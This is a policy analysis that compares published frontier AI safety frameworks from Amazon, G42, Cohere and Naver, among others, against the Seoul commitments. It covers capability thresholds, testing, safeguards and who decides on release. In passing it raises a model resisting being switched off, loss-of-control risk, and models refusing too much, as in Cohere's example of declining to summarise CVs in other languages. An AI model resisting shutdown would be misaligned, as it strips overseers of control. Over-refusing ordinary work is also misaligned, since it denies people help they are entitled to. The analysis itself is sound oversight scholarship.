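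Such a document would contain much of what the Seoul commitments asked for. The Code singles out four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A company has to define tiers of risk based on what its models can measurably do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It also has to estimate when its own models might pass the highest tier. It should decide in advance which events will trigger further tests, such as a model reaching a certain stage of training.

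But Mistral's framework is only inferred from the rules, and even if it exists, Mistral has not kept its promise, because the Seoul signatories undertook to publish their frameworks. Commitment VII allows them to share sensitive details only with governments, so Mistral could have removed passages that revealed commercial secrets or would help an attacker and published the rest. The Future of Life Institute reports that other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

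The same reasoning applies to Zhipu's policy of notifying only a regulator. The policy might help the Chinese authorities respond to a dangerous model, which is important, but it does nothing for people elsewhere who download the model's weights. They can learn what Zhipu would have refused to release only from a published framework.

### Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute

Inflection has the most obvious excuse for publishing no framework, because it has stopped trying to build the most advanced models and so has little need for a plan to control them. It made safety promises at the White House in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Inflection then turned from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to other businesses.

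The timing weakens this excuse, because Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after the upheaval, and already knew how much had changed. The new managers may still have hoped to build frontier models, or they may have signed because the company had joined the earlier pledge and they did not want to drop out. Either way, most people would have accepted a short public statement that the company no longer developed frontier models.

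Few of these explanations fit the Technology Innovation Institute. The Chinese commitments and Chinese regulation do not apply to an Emirati research body, and conditions in the United Arab Emirates did not stop G42 from publishing a framework four days before the Paris summit. The institute may believe that its models are too far from the frontier to need a framework. But it has committed to releasing its language models openly, and by December 2025 METR had found no framework explaining what the institute would test for before a release or what result would lead it to withhold a model.

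## Amazon and G42: frameworks built on capability thresholds

Amazon and G42 followed the leading laboratories in using capability thresholds to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the usual reasons for this choice. Developers can measure a model's capabilities more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster, and capabilities are a better guide to danger than the amount of computing power used to train the model. But they are only an indirect measure of the harm that might follow.

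Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework, and G42 credits both METR and SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI later scored the published frameworks. METR and SaferAI have both assessed documents that they helped to shape.

### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is eight pages long, and the last three describe the company's ordinary computer security. The framework covers models that Amazon develops, not those other developers run on its cloud. Amazon defines its "Critical Capability Thresholds" as abilities that could significantly harm the public "if misused", and it sets one in each of three domains.

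| Domain | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that provides material uplift and would enable a non-expert "to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |
| Offensive cyber operations | Provide material uplift that would enable "a moderately skilled actor" to discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate the work of exploiting them |
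| Automated AI research and development | Do all the work of creating and releasing new frontier models that pose severe risks, so that human researchers are no longer needed |

"Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from the model. In the first two domains, Amazon measures it against what the same person could do with published research and existing tools such as a search engine.

Amazon's CBRN threshold requires a model to enable a non-expert to both produce and deploy a weapon reliably. A model could double a beginner's progress and still fall below the threshold if the beginner rarely ended up with a working weapon. However, Amazon sets no minimum number of casualties, so on a literal reading a crude chemical weapon counts as much as an engineered virus.

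Amazon bases its cyber threshold on a more capable user, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks who knows roughly what to do but needs the model to find unknown flaws and exploit them at scale. Amazon doesn't explain what makes a vulnerability "high-value".

The third threshold is by far the hardest to reach. A model that did nine tenths of the research on its successor, while people did the rest, would not meet it, nor would one that did all the research but produced only harmless successors. Amazon is concerned that automated research could speed up the development of models that are dangerous in other ways, and gives weapons and cyberattacks as examples. Its framework has no threshold for a model that acts against its operators' wishes, which is consistent with its focus on misuse.

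None of the three thresholds includes a number, so Amazon has to judge how much help is "material", much as Anthropic has to judge how much is significant. Amazon also sets no lower level to warn that a model is approaching a threshold, although commitment II of the Seoul text asks companies to check for this.

### How Amazon tests a model and decides on release

Amazon promises to test frontier models during training and before deployment, and to test deployed models again before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable. It first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to look for the most dangerous things the model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and then runs a "safeguards evaluation" to find out whether they are good enough.

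Amazon lists three methods and expects most decisions to need more than one:

- **Automated benchmarks** are sets of questions or tasks that software can score. Amazon uses public ones and private ones that it has written with experts. They make it easy to compare models, but a good score on a biology quiz does not prove that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.
- **Expert red-teaming** means that specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. Amazon uses its own staff, outside firms and academics.
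- **Uplift studies** compare people who have the model with people who don't. They come closest to measuring the CBRN and cyber thresholds directly, since both thresholds are about how much more a person can do with the model.

Once a model reaches a threshold, Amazon must apply safety measures, which stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and security measures, which stop people from stealing the model weights or removing the other protections. Amazon's examples of safety measures include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to behave as intended, and filtering users' requests and the model's answers. It also tries to make models hard for customers to retrain for harmful purposes.

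However, Amazon describes these as its current measures, so they are already in use on models that have not reached any threshold. The security appendix also describes in detail encrypted storage, hardware keys for staff and operations that need two people, but Amazon calls these a baseline for stronger protections that it is still designing. Amazon explains very little about what it would change if a model became dangerous.

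Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern across the twelve frameworks they studied, where companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Leaving the safeguards unspecified is defensible, because attackers change their methods and a list of filters from early 2025 could be outdated by the time anyone needed it. A company can still set the standard that its safeguards must meet. Amazon does this only loosely. It gives preventing "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors" as an example of adequate mitigation, but doesn't say how often an attacker has to fail.

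Amazon's "senior leadership" decides whether to release a model. If the model exceeds a threshold, the team that tested it reports the finding to the senior vice-president in charge of its development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the plan for safeguards, approve the safeguards before deployment, and review the results of the safeguards evaluation as part of the release decision.

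This is a clear process for reporting bad news up the company, and it involves the chief security officer. But Amazon names no single person with the final say and gives nobody a veto, so the text does not settle what happens if the head of model development wants to launch and the chief security officer objects. It also gives outsiders no part in the decision.

Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety tests when it launches a frontier model. Because this promise applies only at launch, Amazon would not have to publish anything about a model it withheld as too dangerous, though this is arguably the case that governments and other developers would most want to hear about.

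### Amazon's missing condition for halting development

If the safeguards fall short, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has found and applied better ones. It does not qualify this promise with phrases such as "may consider" or "where appropriate". Amazon repeated in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a later set of answers for the OECD, that it will apply safeguards before deploying any model that reaches a threshold.

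METR credits Amazon with a condition for halting deployment but not one for halting development, and the framework's text supports this. Amazon commits only to withholding deployment or public release, both in the introduction and in the passages on thresholds, testing, safeguards and governance. It never commits to stopping training. Because Amazon tests models during training, it could find partway through that a model had crossed the CBRN threshold, and the framework would still allow it to make the model more capable.

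Amazon could reply that a model nobody outside the company can use poses little danger. The framework requires security measures as soon as Amazon determines that a model has reached a threshold, whether or not it plans to launch the model. If those measures work, criminals can't get the weights, and further training harms no one.

That is a fairly good answer for weapons and cyberattacks if the security is adequate, but Amazon doesn't commit to pausing if it isn't. The answer is much weaker for automated AI research, because the most likely users of a model that could replace AI researchers are Amazon's own AI researchers. They could use it inside the company for months, on exactly the research that Amazon warns about, because the framework's only firm requirement to stop applies to public release. Commitment IV of the Seoul text covers development as well as deployment, so Amazon's promise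 covers only half of it.

### G42's two thresholds

G42 monitors two capabilities, which it calls an initial list. A model reaches the biological threshold if it meets either of two conditions. In the passages METR quotes, the first is that the model enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. The second is that the model helps design new biological weapons "with substantially greater potential for damage", so a model that could help only professionals do this would still count.

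A model crosses G42's cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Including unsecured targets makes the threshold easier to reach, because many important systems are badly protected and breaking into them takes less capability. But "powerful" and "critical" are as open to interpretation as Amazon's "material".

G42 also raises the problem of biological design tools, AI models specialised for biological problems, which a framework written only for chatbots would miss. It acknowledges that there is less research on how to test these tools or make them safe, and says it must develop new measures for them over time. G42 deserves credit for admitting this gap, but doing so doesn't give it a way to test the tools.

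G42 has been inconsistent about whether it has a third threshold. In its press release of 6 February 2025, it claimed "clear capability thresholds" for biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and autonomous decision-making. Its website, however, lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions. METR also counts two thresholds, and G42 seems to have announced a third that it only intended to add.

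To find out whether a model is near a threshold, G42 starts with preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. If these can't rule out a dangerous ability, it runs in-depth tests, where it tries to get the model's best possible performance by refining the instructions, retraining the model, giving it tools and overcoming its refusals. It may also test a model in the language it was built for, such as Arabic or Hindi. This is sensible, since a model could refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in Arabic.

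The first step includes a shortcut. If G42's model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that has been evaluated as definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a developer behind the frontier a lot of expensive work and will usually give the right answer. But benchmark scores don't track dangerous ability perfectly, and a model with mediocre scores might still be unusually good at explaining laboratory work to a beginner. The shortcut also relies on the other organisation's model having been evaluated soundly, and it becomes less useful as the best models improve and fewer of them are definitively below the threshold.

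### G42's tiers of safeguards

G42 has four levels of deployment safeguards to protect against misuse of a released product and four levels of security safeguards to protect against theft. The table combines the aims that METR quotes from the framework with the measures listed on G42's website.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures | No special measures; G42 may release the model openly |
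| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably obtain CBRN weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks; measures include live monitoring and filtering of requests | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights; measures include access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | The model withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse; measures include red-teaming and release in phases | The weights withstand concerted, state-backed attempts at theft; measures include encryption and access that needs several people's approval |
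| 4 | The model withstands concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | The weights withstand concerted, state-backed attempts at theft |

This is better than Amazon's approach in one respect, because each level above the first requires the safeguards to achieve a stated result. A tester who obtained weapons advice from a level 2 model could report that the safeguards had failed. Level 2 also extends beyond the thresholds to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, fraud and misinformation, although G42 monitors models only for biological and cyber abilities.

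The upper levels are less well thought out. Security levels 3 and 4 have almost the same aim, and it is hard to see what a company would do differently to move from one to the other. G42's website first lists red-teaming of products at deployment level 3, but a company can hardly know that a level 2 model resists a determined user without such testing. The website is only a summary, so G42 may do more at each level than it lists there.

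G42's existing thresholds seem to require level 2 safeguards. When a model reaches one, G42 promises to update the framework with a more advanced threshold that requires stronger safeguards, such as level 3. That makes sense only if the existing thresholds require level 2. If so, G42 could not openly release the weights of a model that reaches a threshold, because level 2 security is meant to prevent others from obtaining them.

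If G42 can't achieve the necessary deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't achieve the necessary security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Amazon has no equivalent of this second rule. G42 is right to tie the pause to security, since theft is the main way for an unreleased model to cause harm outside the company. But G42's deployment rule is weaker than Amazon's, which rules out deploying an inadequately protected model. G42 only has to restrict deployment, which could mean anything from cancelling the launch to selling the model to fewer customers.

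### G42's governance board and the promised outside review

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. Aletihad, an Emirati newspaper, reported that Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the board, and that its other members are Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, the general counsel. The board regularly reviews whether G42's most capable models comply with the framework. It also investigates reports of violations, takes serious ones to the company's executive leadership committee, and prepares a response plan. It may propose changes to the framework, but the committee must approve them.

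None of the board's four members is in charge of building or selling models, which is a point in its favour. But all four work for G42, and the committee above them is made up of the company's leaders, so an independent check would have to come from outside the company.

G42 promised annual external reviews, but it described their purpose in two ways. In its press release, G42 said it would "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance". In the framework, as METR quotes it, G42 promises an annual external review "to ensure adequacy", which will compare its practices with industry standards.

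A review of adequacy assesses whether G42's rules are good enough, while a review of compliance assesses whether G42 followed them. An expert could do most of an adequacy review with only a copy of the framework and a few competitors' frameworks. A compliance reviewer would need test results, records of the board's decisions and access to the staff who made them. A company could pass an adequacy review every year while ignoring its framework completely. The review described in G42's framework is slightly closer to a compliance review because it refers to G42's practices, but it compares them with other companies' practices rather than with G42's own promises.

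The press release is also a public promise, so it is reasonable to hold G42 to the wider version. That version would do more to meet commitment VIII of the Seoul text, on the role of outsiders. The promise is still weak, because G42 does not, in either passage, name a reviewer, say who will choose one, or commit to publishing the findings. G42 placed the promise under the words "Independent Audits", but mentions only internal audits there. The company separately promised an annual transparency report, and G42 could choose to include the reviewer's conclusions in that report.

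G42 published a plan on its website to phase in its framework. It would spend the first six months setting up governance, basic security and definitions of capabilities. Red-teaming exercises and wider monitoring would follow in the next six months, and continuous improvement and work with outsiders would come after the first year. If the first phase began in February 2025, a model that G42 released that spring would have come out before the company had finished defining the capabilities to look for. Most companies would need time to phase in a new system, but G42 could easily have added that it would not sell any model near a threshold until the second phase was complete.

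### One dangerous model under both frameworks

Suppose each company is about to release the same new model. Testers ask sixty volunteers who have taken one introductory biology course to attempt ten harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as making and spreading a dangerous microbe. Half the volunteers have only a search engine, and the other half also have the model with its refusals switched off. The first group completes three tasks on average and the second completes seven. The second group fails mostly on the last few tasks, which concern spreading the microbe.

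The model very probably meets G42's biological threshold. The volunteers have exactly the level of experience G42 describes, and detailed advice from the model has taken them most of the way. G42 refers only to developing the weapon and doesn't require it to work reliably.

It is less clear whether the model crosses Amazon's CBRN threshold. The uplift looks material, since the volunteers completed more than twice as many tasks. But they did not "reliably produce and deploy" anything, so a strict reader at Amazon could conclude that the model fell below the threshold and approve its release with the usual safeguards. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, substantial help with production would be enough, because the test is whether a model would significantly help people with limited expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" a biological threat.

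If Amazon's evaluators take the more cautious view, both companies have to act.

| | Amazon | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Tell senior leaders; apply safety and security measures | Raise deployment and security safeguards, apparently to level 2 |
| Standard to meet | The safeguards "adequately mitigate" the risk | Even a determined user can't reliably obtain weapons advice, and thieves are highly unlikely to get the weights |
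| If users can still obtain the advice | Do not deploy | Restrict deployment |
| If the weights are not secure enough | Do not deploy; training may continue | Pause further development of capabilities |
| Change to the framework | None required | Add a more advanced threshold |

Both frameworks leave important decisions to the companies. Amazon would choose the safeguards, how often they may fail, and who makes the final decision. G42's standard is more definite, but the company would decide what restricting deployment means. It could withhold the model from the public, supply it to governments and large companies, and claim with some justification that it had followed the rule.

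G42 might also never run the trial, because it could first clear the model using its benchmark shortcut. Amazon has no such shortcut, but it doesn't promise an uplift study for every model either. Both companies could miss the danger because they hadn't looked for it in the right way.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Both texts described here date from February 2025, and METR had recorded no new version of either by December 2025. When Amazon reported to the OECD on its risk practices, it still linked to the original PDF, though it also cited an evaluation it had since carried out under the framework. In May 2026, G42's download page mentioned no new version either.

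Amazon promised to review its framework every year, so the first review was due by February 2026. It committed to changing the text only "as necessary", so it could have held the review, decided that no changes were needed, and kept its promise without publishing anything. An unchanged framework is therefore poor evidence that Amazon forgot about it. Publishing a dated note to confirm that the review had taken place would have taken almost no effort.

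An unchanged framework is more informative in G42's case, because G42 must add a more advanced threshold once a model reaches an existing one. If G42 had added none by May 2026, either it had not found that any of its models had reached a threshold, or it had found one that had and did not follow its own rule.

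## Cohere and Naver: frameworks built on other ideas

METR counts the documents from Cohere and Naver as safety frameworks, although neither contains a capability threshold. That alone doesn't disqualify them, because the Seoul text lets companies set thresholds in other ways, including by the setting in which people will use a model. Both companies emphasize setting. Cohere rates harms by how likely and serious they are inside the businesses that buy its models. Naver's June 2024 framework sorted AI systems partly by purpose, and its July 2026 replacement sorts the services Naver offers. But it is much harder to find the point at which either company would now refuse to release something dangerous.

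### The harms Cohere rates

Cohere sells language models to businesses and public bodies, which use them to answer customers' questions, search financial records and summarise contracts. Its 19-page Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (Cohere, 2025) divides the risks from a model's capabilities into two categories. Malicious use means deliberately using the model to help with a crime, such as writing malware or producing child sexual abuse material. Harmful output is unintended damage that the model does in ordinary use. Cohere gives four examples and rates each in a business setting.

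| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | Summarising CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user misusing a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asking for code to use in cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

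Cohere considers both crimes unlikely because employers usually control what their staff may do with company systems. It adds that the risks would be different if the same models were used in a consumer chatbot.

Cohere's priorities are the reverse of Amazon's. The only harm Cohere rates high on both scales is a biased summary that keeps an applicant from getting a job, and its table doesn't include weapons. The ranking is sensible for problems likely to arise in offices over the next year, but a ranking that starts from likelihood will tend to put severe risks last, because most of them are unlikely events with terrible results. Malware is the only entry that could become a severe risk in the Seoul sense, and Cohere applies the same release rule to it as to everything else.

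### Cohere's security controls

Cohere writes more concretely about security. It calls its approach defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't expose everything. Staff need more than a password to log in, and they can access only what their role requires, when they need it. Cohere restricts access to unreleased model weights even further. It monitors its network and devices for intruders and pays outsiders who report flaws. It aligns its programme with SOC 2 Type II, a standard that auditors use to check how a company protects data over a period of time.

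Cohere delivers many of its models in containers, software packages that customers can run on their own machines. Before a significant release, an independent firm tries to break into the container and the model. Cohere also guards against attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model will read).

Customers can adjust some of the safeguards. In "strict" mode the model avoids profanity, explicit content and violence, while "contextual" mode would let a history teacher ask about a massacre. Cohere tests whether the model refuses too much or too little, and points out that unnecessary refusals can also be harmful. For example, a model that more often refused to summarise CVs written in languages other than English would put those applicants at a disadvantage.

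These protections cover much of the requirements in commitment III for unreleased weights, but they become weaker once a model leaves Cohere's own systems. Cohere offers private installations where it has no access to the customer's data. This privacy appeals to banks, but it also prevents Cohere from seeing whether someone at a bank is asking the model for malware. Where Cohere can directly see how people use a model, it looks for abuse and can close accounts. Elsewhere it relies on customers to monitor their own users.

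### Cohere's test for releasing a model

Cohere has a rule for deciding when a model is safe enough to sell, which it calls a "bright line". A new model is acceptable if tests show no significant regression from the versions Cohere has already launched. The chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist.

This rule is easier to apply than Amazon's thresholds, because a tester can compare two sets of results more easily than decide whether a model gives "material" help to a criminal. It also applies to every significant new version, however modest the model's capabilities. But the rule compares a model only with its predecessor, and a more capable model can be more dangerous without doing worse on any test.

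In a hypothetical case, the old model refuses 97 of 100 requests for malware and answers the other three with code that doesn't run. The new model also refuses 97, but its three answers work. The new model passes on refusal rate because the rate has not fallen. If Cohere had tested whether the code worked, the better code might even have looked like an improvement.

Small declines could also add up. If each version refused one fewer request than the last, and Cohere judged each change insignificant, the total would fall from 97 to 92 over five versions and every model would still pass. Cohere could solve this by also comparing every model with a fixed standard. But no comparison can detect a decline in something Cohere has never measured, which matters for weapons because Cohere bases its assurance tests on risks it can already observe.

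### The case for judging risk in context

The best part of Cohere's argument is that a model's risk depends on who uses it and under what oversight. A model that can write malware is more dangerous when used by an anonymous stranger than by an insurance clerk whose employer knows their name and records every request. Testing the model alone can't measure this difference. A supplier that knows its customers can match its safeguards to their work, data and legal duties, which will probably prevent more harm than applying the same rule everywhere.

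The argument is also practical. Safety staff have limited time, and work on an imagined bioweapon takes time away from the CV tool that thousands of applicants will face this month. Researchers have studied discrimination by language models extensively, and a company can measure it today. If a customer finds a fault, Cohere can fix it and check whether the fix worked.

Cohere is much less confident about the evidence for catastrophic risks. It accepts that long-term risks are important, but argues that studies of them often do not explain clearly how the harm would happen. In its view, research on biological weapons looked mainly at whether a model provides information, ignored the other steps between information and an attack, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. If a search engine would have helped just as much, the model has added nothing, and a threshold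 based on its answers would stop a harmless product.

That was a reasonable complaint about early tests, many of which were little more than biology quizzes. But it is a stronger reason to demand better studies than to have no threshold, because a threshold is a plan for something that might happen. Cohere could commit to withholding a model if a well-designed trial showed that beginners got much further towards a weapon with it than with a search engine. If Cohere is right to be sceptical, no model will fail that trial and the company will lose only the cost of running it.

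More evidence has also appeared since February 2025. METR's December 2025 comparison cites OpenAI's finding that its deep research system, before OpenAI added safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It also describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much a model helped novices. These are the developers' own assessments of models more advanced than many that businesses buy, so they don't prove that Cohere's models are dangerous, but they make the risk harder to dismiss as speculation.

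### Whether context replaces a threshold

Cohere could have met the Seoul requirement without copying anyone's capability thresholds. For example, it could have promised to supply a model that writes reliable malware only to customers who verify their users, keep records and report abuse, and to withhold it from everyone if customers couldn't meet those conditions. This context-based threshold would define which risk is intolerable, in which setting, and what Cohere would do in response.

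Cohere explains why context changes a risk, but never says how severe a risk must be to be unacceptable in any context. Its bright line would allow it to keep releasing a dangerous model as long as each version was no worse than the one before. METR finds no conditions in the framework for halting deployment or development. Cohere has therefore given an argument instead of the rule that Seoul commitments II and IV call for. SaferAI later gave the framework the lowest score in its study.

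Cohere's assumptions about context are also less reliable than the table of harms suggests. It gives customer support as an example of how businesses use its models, but the person typing there may be a member of the public rather than an employee. Many of its users first build applications through its online interface, then move to more controlled installations. Cohere also lists model theft among the dangers it prepares for, and a thief would have the weights outside any business setting, without the safeguards that depended on an employer.

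There is no sign that Cohere has revised the framework. The document is labelled V1.0, and Cohere still describes it in the original February 2025 announcement as the first published version. Cohere's list of articles about secure AI shows no post about a new version from then until the end of June 2025, and METR had recorded no update by December 2025. Cohere promised updates as it developed new practices but set no date for them, so it has not broken that promise.

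### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver runs a large South Korean search and shopping portal and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) names two categories of risk, "loss of control" and "misuse". It defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species"; Amazon and G42 have no threshold for a comparable risk. Misuse means using an AI system to develop dangerous biochemical weapons, or otherwise using it against its original purpose.

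For loss of control, Naver relied on regular reviews. It divided AI systems into three levels of technology and set a timetable for each:

- **Hyperscale AI** had no review cycle.
- **Frontier AI**, the most capable systems that exist or will exist within a few years, needed a review every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.
- **Future AI** would get a timetable once its capabilities became clearer.

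A fixed calendar is a good idea, because a company that reviews its models only before a launch may miss dangers that appear between launches. The sixfold rule is less clear. Performance can't mean a test score, because a model that scores 20 per cent can't improve to 120 per cent. Naver suggested the amount of computing used in training as an indicator. By that measure, a developer that quadrupled its computing every year would take about fifteen months to reach a sixfold increase, and would have held several quarterly reviews by then. The rule would matter only after a sudden jump, such as the completion of a much larger model.

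It is also unclear whether the timetable applied to Naver's own models, because Naver did not name the models it covered. In the same document, Naver describes itself as the third in the world to build a "hyperscale" language model centred on its own language, and hyperscale is the level with no review cycle. Naver may have used the word loosely and meant to treat HyperCLOVA X as frontier AI, since it also wrote that language models should have periodic reviews.

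The larger gap is in what happens after a review. Naver said it would look for warning signs and examine whether risk grows as AI advances, but it didn't describe a test, say what result would be worrying, or explain how it would respond to one. A reviewer who found that a model had resisted being switched off would learn little from the framework beyond when the next review was due.

### The 2024 matrix for misuse

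Naver's rules for misuse were more definite. It sorted systems by their purpose and by how much they needed guardrails, such as filters or limits on what a model will do. This produced four possible decisions.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Release, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Release only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

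The bottom right cell is the closest thing to a red line in either company's documents, and it restricts release as firmly as Amazon's promise does. Based on this framework, METR credits Naver with a condition for halting deployment but finds none for halting development, so Naver could have continued to train a model it had decided not to release.

But Naver quickly weakened the prohibition. In the framework, it described the case as one that might arise "in theory". In the accompanying press release, it said it would withhold systems needing extensive safety measures, whatever their intended use, until it had reduced the risks enough. By that description, "do not deploy" means "do not deploy yet", and the two cells on the right of the matrix have nearly the same effect. Naver also did not define a high need for guardrails, so it could avoid the prohibition by rating the need as low.

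### Why Naver changed its approach

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) shifts the focus from models to services. It is dated 7 July 2026, and Naver presented it the next day at a safety forum in Seoul. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that the company has moved from a single standard based on performance to one that considers context, use and impact.

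Naver gives three reasons. The first is its business strategy, On-Service AI, which puts AI into existing products such as search and shopping. Much like Cohere, Naver argues that the same model can need different safeguards in different products. An error in a restaurant recommendation does little harm, while the same kind of error in advice about medicines could kill someone.

Another reason is that Naver's services increasingly combine several models, some from other companies, and a combination can fail even when each model works well on its own. Suppose a small model screens questions before a large one answers them, but was built to screen only typed questions. If Naver then lets users send photographs, a dangerous request in a photograph could reach the large model unscreened. Testing the two models separately might never reveal this, so testing the finished service is an improvement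 on the 2024 approach.

South Korean law had also changed, with the AI Basic Act taking effect on 22 January 2026. Naver uses the Act's definition of "High-Impact AI" to decide which of its services belong in the most sensitive group. Using the same categories for its own policy and for the regulator makes sense for a company with tens of millions of users in Korea.

All three reasons explain why Naver added checks on services, but not why it dropped checks on models. The 2026 text doesn't mention loss of control, weapons or the quarterly review. Yet in it Naver says that its services are expanding into agents, which reason and act for users within limits they set. Loss of control is a more practical concern for an agent that can spend money than for the chatbots of 2024. Naver promises only to examine whether such changes create risks that it needs to define.

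Naver could make a better defence but doesn't. If it increasingly builds services on other developers' models, those developers are better placed to test what the models can do, and the Seoul commitments cover only a company's own frontier models. That would justify a shorter section on models, but not leaving them out while Naver still develops its own.

### Nine risk categories and a new matrix

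Naver now classifies risks by who could be harmed and what they could lose. It aims to protect users, other members of society, and what it calls the AI service ecosystem. For each of these groups it considers life and physical safety, economic value, and unjust discrimination, giving nine categories. For example, a shopping agent that steers a user towards a fraudulent seller threatens that user's economic value. A navigation service that sends drivers the wrong way down a motorway threatens the physical safety of users and everyone else on the road.

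This is broader than the 2024 framework and will probably cover more of the harms that Naver's customers encounter. A biological attack would fit too, as a threat to the lives of members of society, but it would share that category with the navigation error. The taxonomy has no separate category for very large-scale harm. 정 (Jeong) reported in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* in September 2026 that Naver has since divided the risks of its services into 110 items. The article does not list them, so some may concern weapons.

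The new matrix determines how much care a service needs. A service belongs to the "special domain" if it operates in an area of High-Impact AI under the Act, and to the general domain otherwise.

| Service | Naver's rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
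| General domain, broad use or high impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low risk | Sets up safety measures, then deals with problems after launch |

Every cell in the new matrix leads to a launch, whereas two cells in the 2024 matrix stopped a release, at least temporarily.

### A biochemistry model under both matrices

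Imagine Naver has trained a model to help drug companies design new compounds. During testing, chemists discover that it will also design nerve agents. It refuses direct requests, but rewording the question usually gets an answer.

Under the 2024 matrix, this is a special-purpose system, and Naver gave biochemical weaponisation as its example of a special use. The need for guardrails is high, so the model in its present state falls in the "do not deploy" cell. If Naver built an effective filter, it could argue that the remaining need for guardrails was low and release the model to authorised users. The press release describes that outcome for biochemical tools, which Naver would open only to people with specific qualifications.

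Under the 2026 matrix, Naver must first determine whether the service, a tool for drug designers, counts as High-Impact AI under the Act. If it does, it belongs to the special domain, and its effect on life and physical safety puts it in the highest rating. Naver must then assess its impact before launch and evaluate it afterwards. If it doesn't, it belongs to the general domain, and Naver only has to take suitable safety measures in advance.

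Naver could still refuse to launch it. Its safety evaluations determine whether a service meets the company's standards, and a sensible company would presumably not launch one that failed. But Naver doesn't publish the standards in the framework or commit to any particular consequence of failing them. Its 2024 rules required it to withhold this model, while its 2026 rules allow it to release the model as long as it does the assessment first.

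The two matrices are hard to compare directly because they have different axes. The 2024 matrix sorts systems by purpose and need for guardrails, while the 2026 matrix sorts services by legal domain, breadth of use and impact. A special purpose is not the same as a special domain, so the difference between the old "do not deploy" cell and the new "high risk" cell does not by itself show a change of policy. If Naver's search assistant, a less specialised product, could design nerve agents, the 2024 framework would have delayed it until Naver had taken further safety measures, and the 2026 framework would also require safety measures in advance. The two frameworks are fairly close for that product. The difference is greatest for specialised, dangerous systems, where a prohibition matters most.

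### Who decides at Naver

Naver's board of directors, acting through its risk management committee, has had the final say under both frameworks. The board is a more clearly defined decision-maker than Amazon's "senior leadership", and it is further from the people who build the product than Cohere's chief scientist is. But this arrangement works only if difficult cases reach the board. In 2024, a body called the Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, and a risk management working group chose which issues to take to the board.

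Naver's 2026 arrangement has three layers. The teams that run services and develop models apply the framework in their daily work. The second layer is the risk management working group and the AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The board oversees both. Under a procedure called CHEC 2.0, service teams consult the Center from the planning of a service until after its launch. It adds safety to the original 2022 version, which covered ethics.

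Naver's permanent safety centre is a clear improvement on discussions between departments, and it sits outside the teams that launch products. Naver calls the centre independent, but the centre also trains and supports the teams whose work it manages, and it may find it awkward to reject a service it helped to design. The framework doesn't specify which cases must go to the board. Requiring a board vote on every service rated "high risk" would have been an obvious rule, and would have partly made up for the missing prohibition.

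Naver also now promises to seek advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions, and to publish regular reports on its safety work. These promises relate to commitments VII and VIII of the Seoul text. Naver doesn't promise to publish or follow the experts' advice.

### Whether the 2024 framework is still in force

In August 2026, a reader could easily have mistaken the 2024 framework on Naver's website for current policy. The English file and the Korean edition of Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) were both still available for download. Both give the original date of 17 June 2024 and name the AI Safety Center as the manager. That centre did not exist until March 2026, so somebody edited the files that month or later, but the English governance section still names the Future AI Center, as did the text that Naver (2024) posted in August 2024. The 2026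 framework contains no clause that withdraws the older one.

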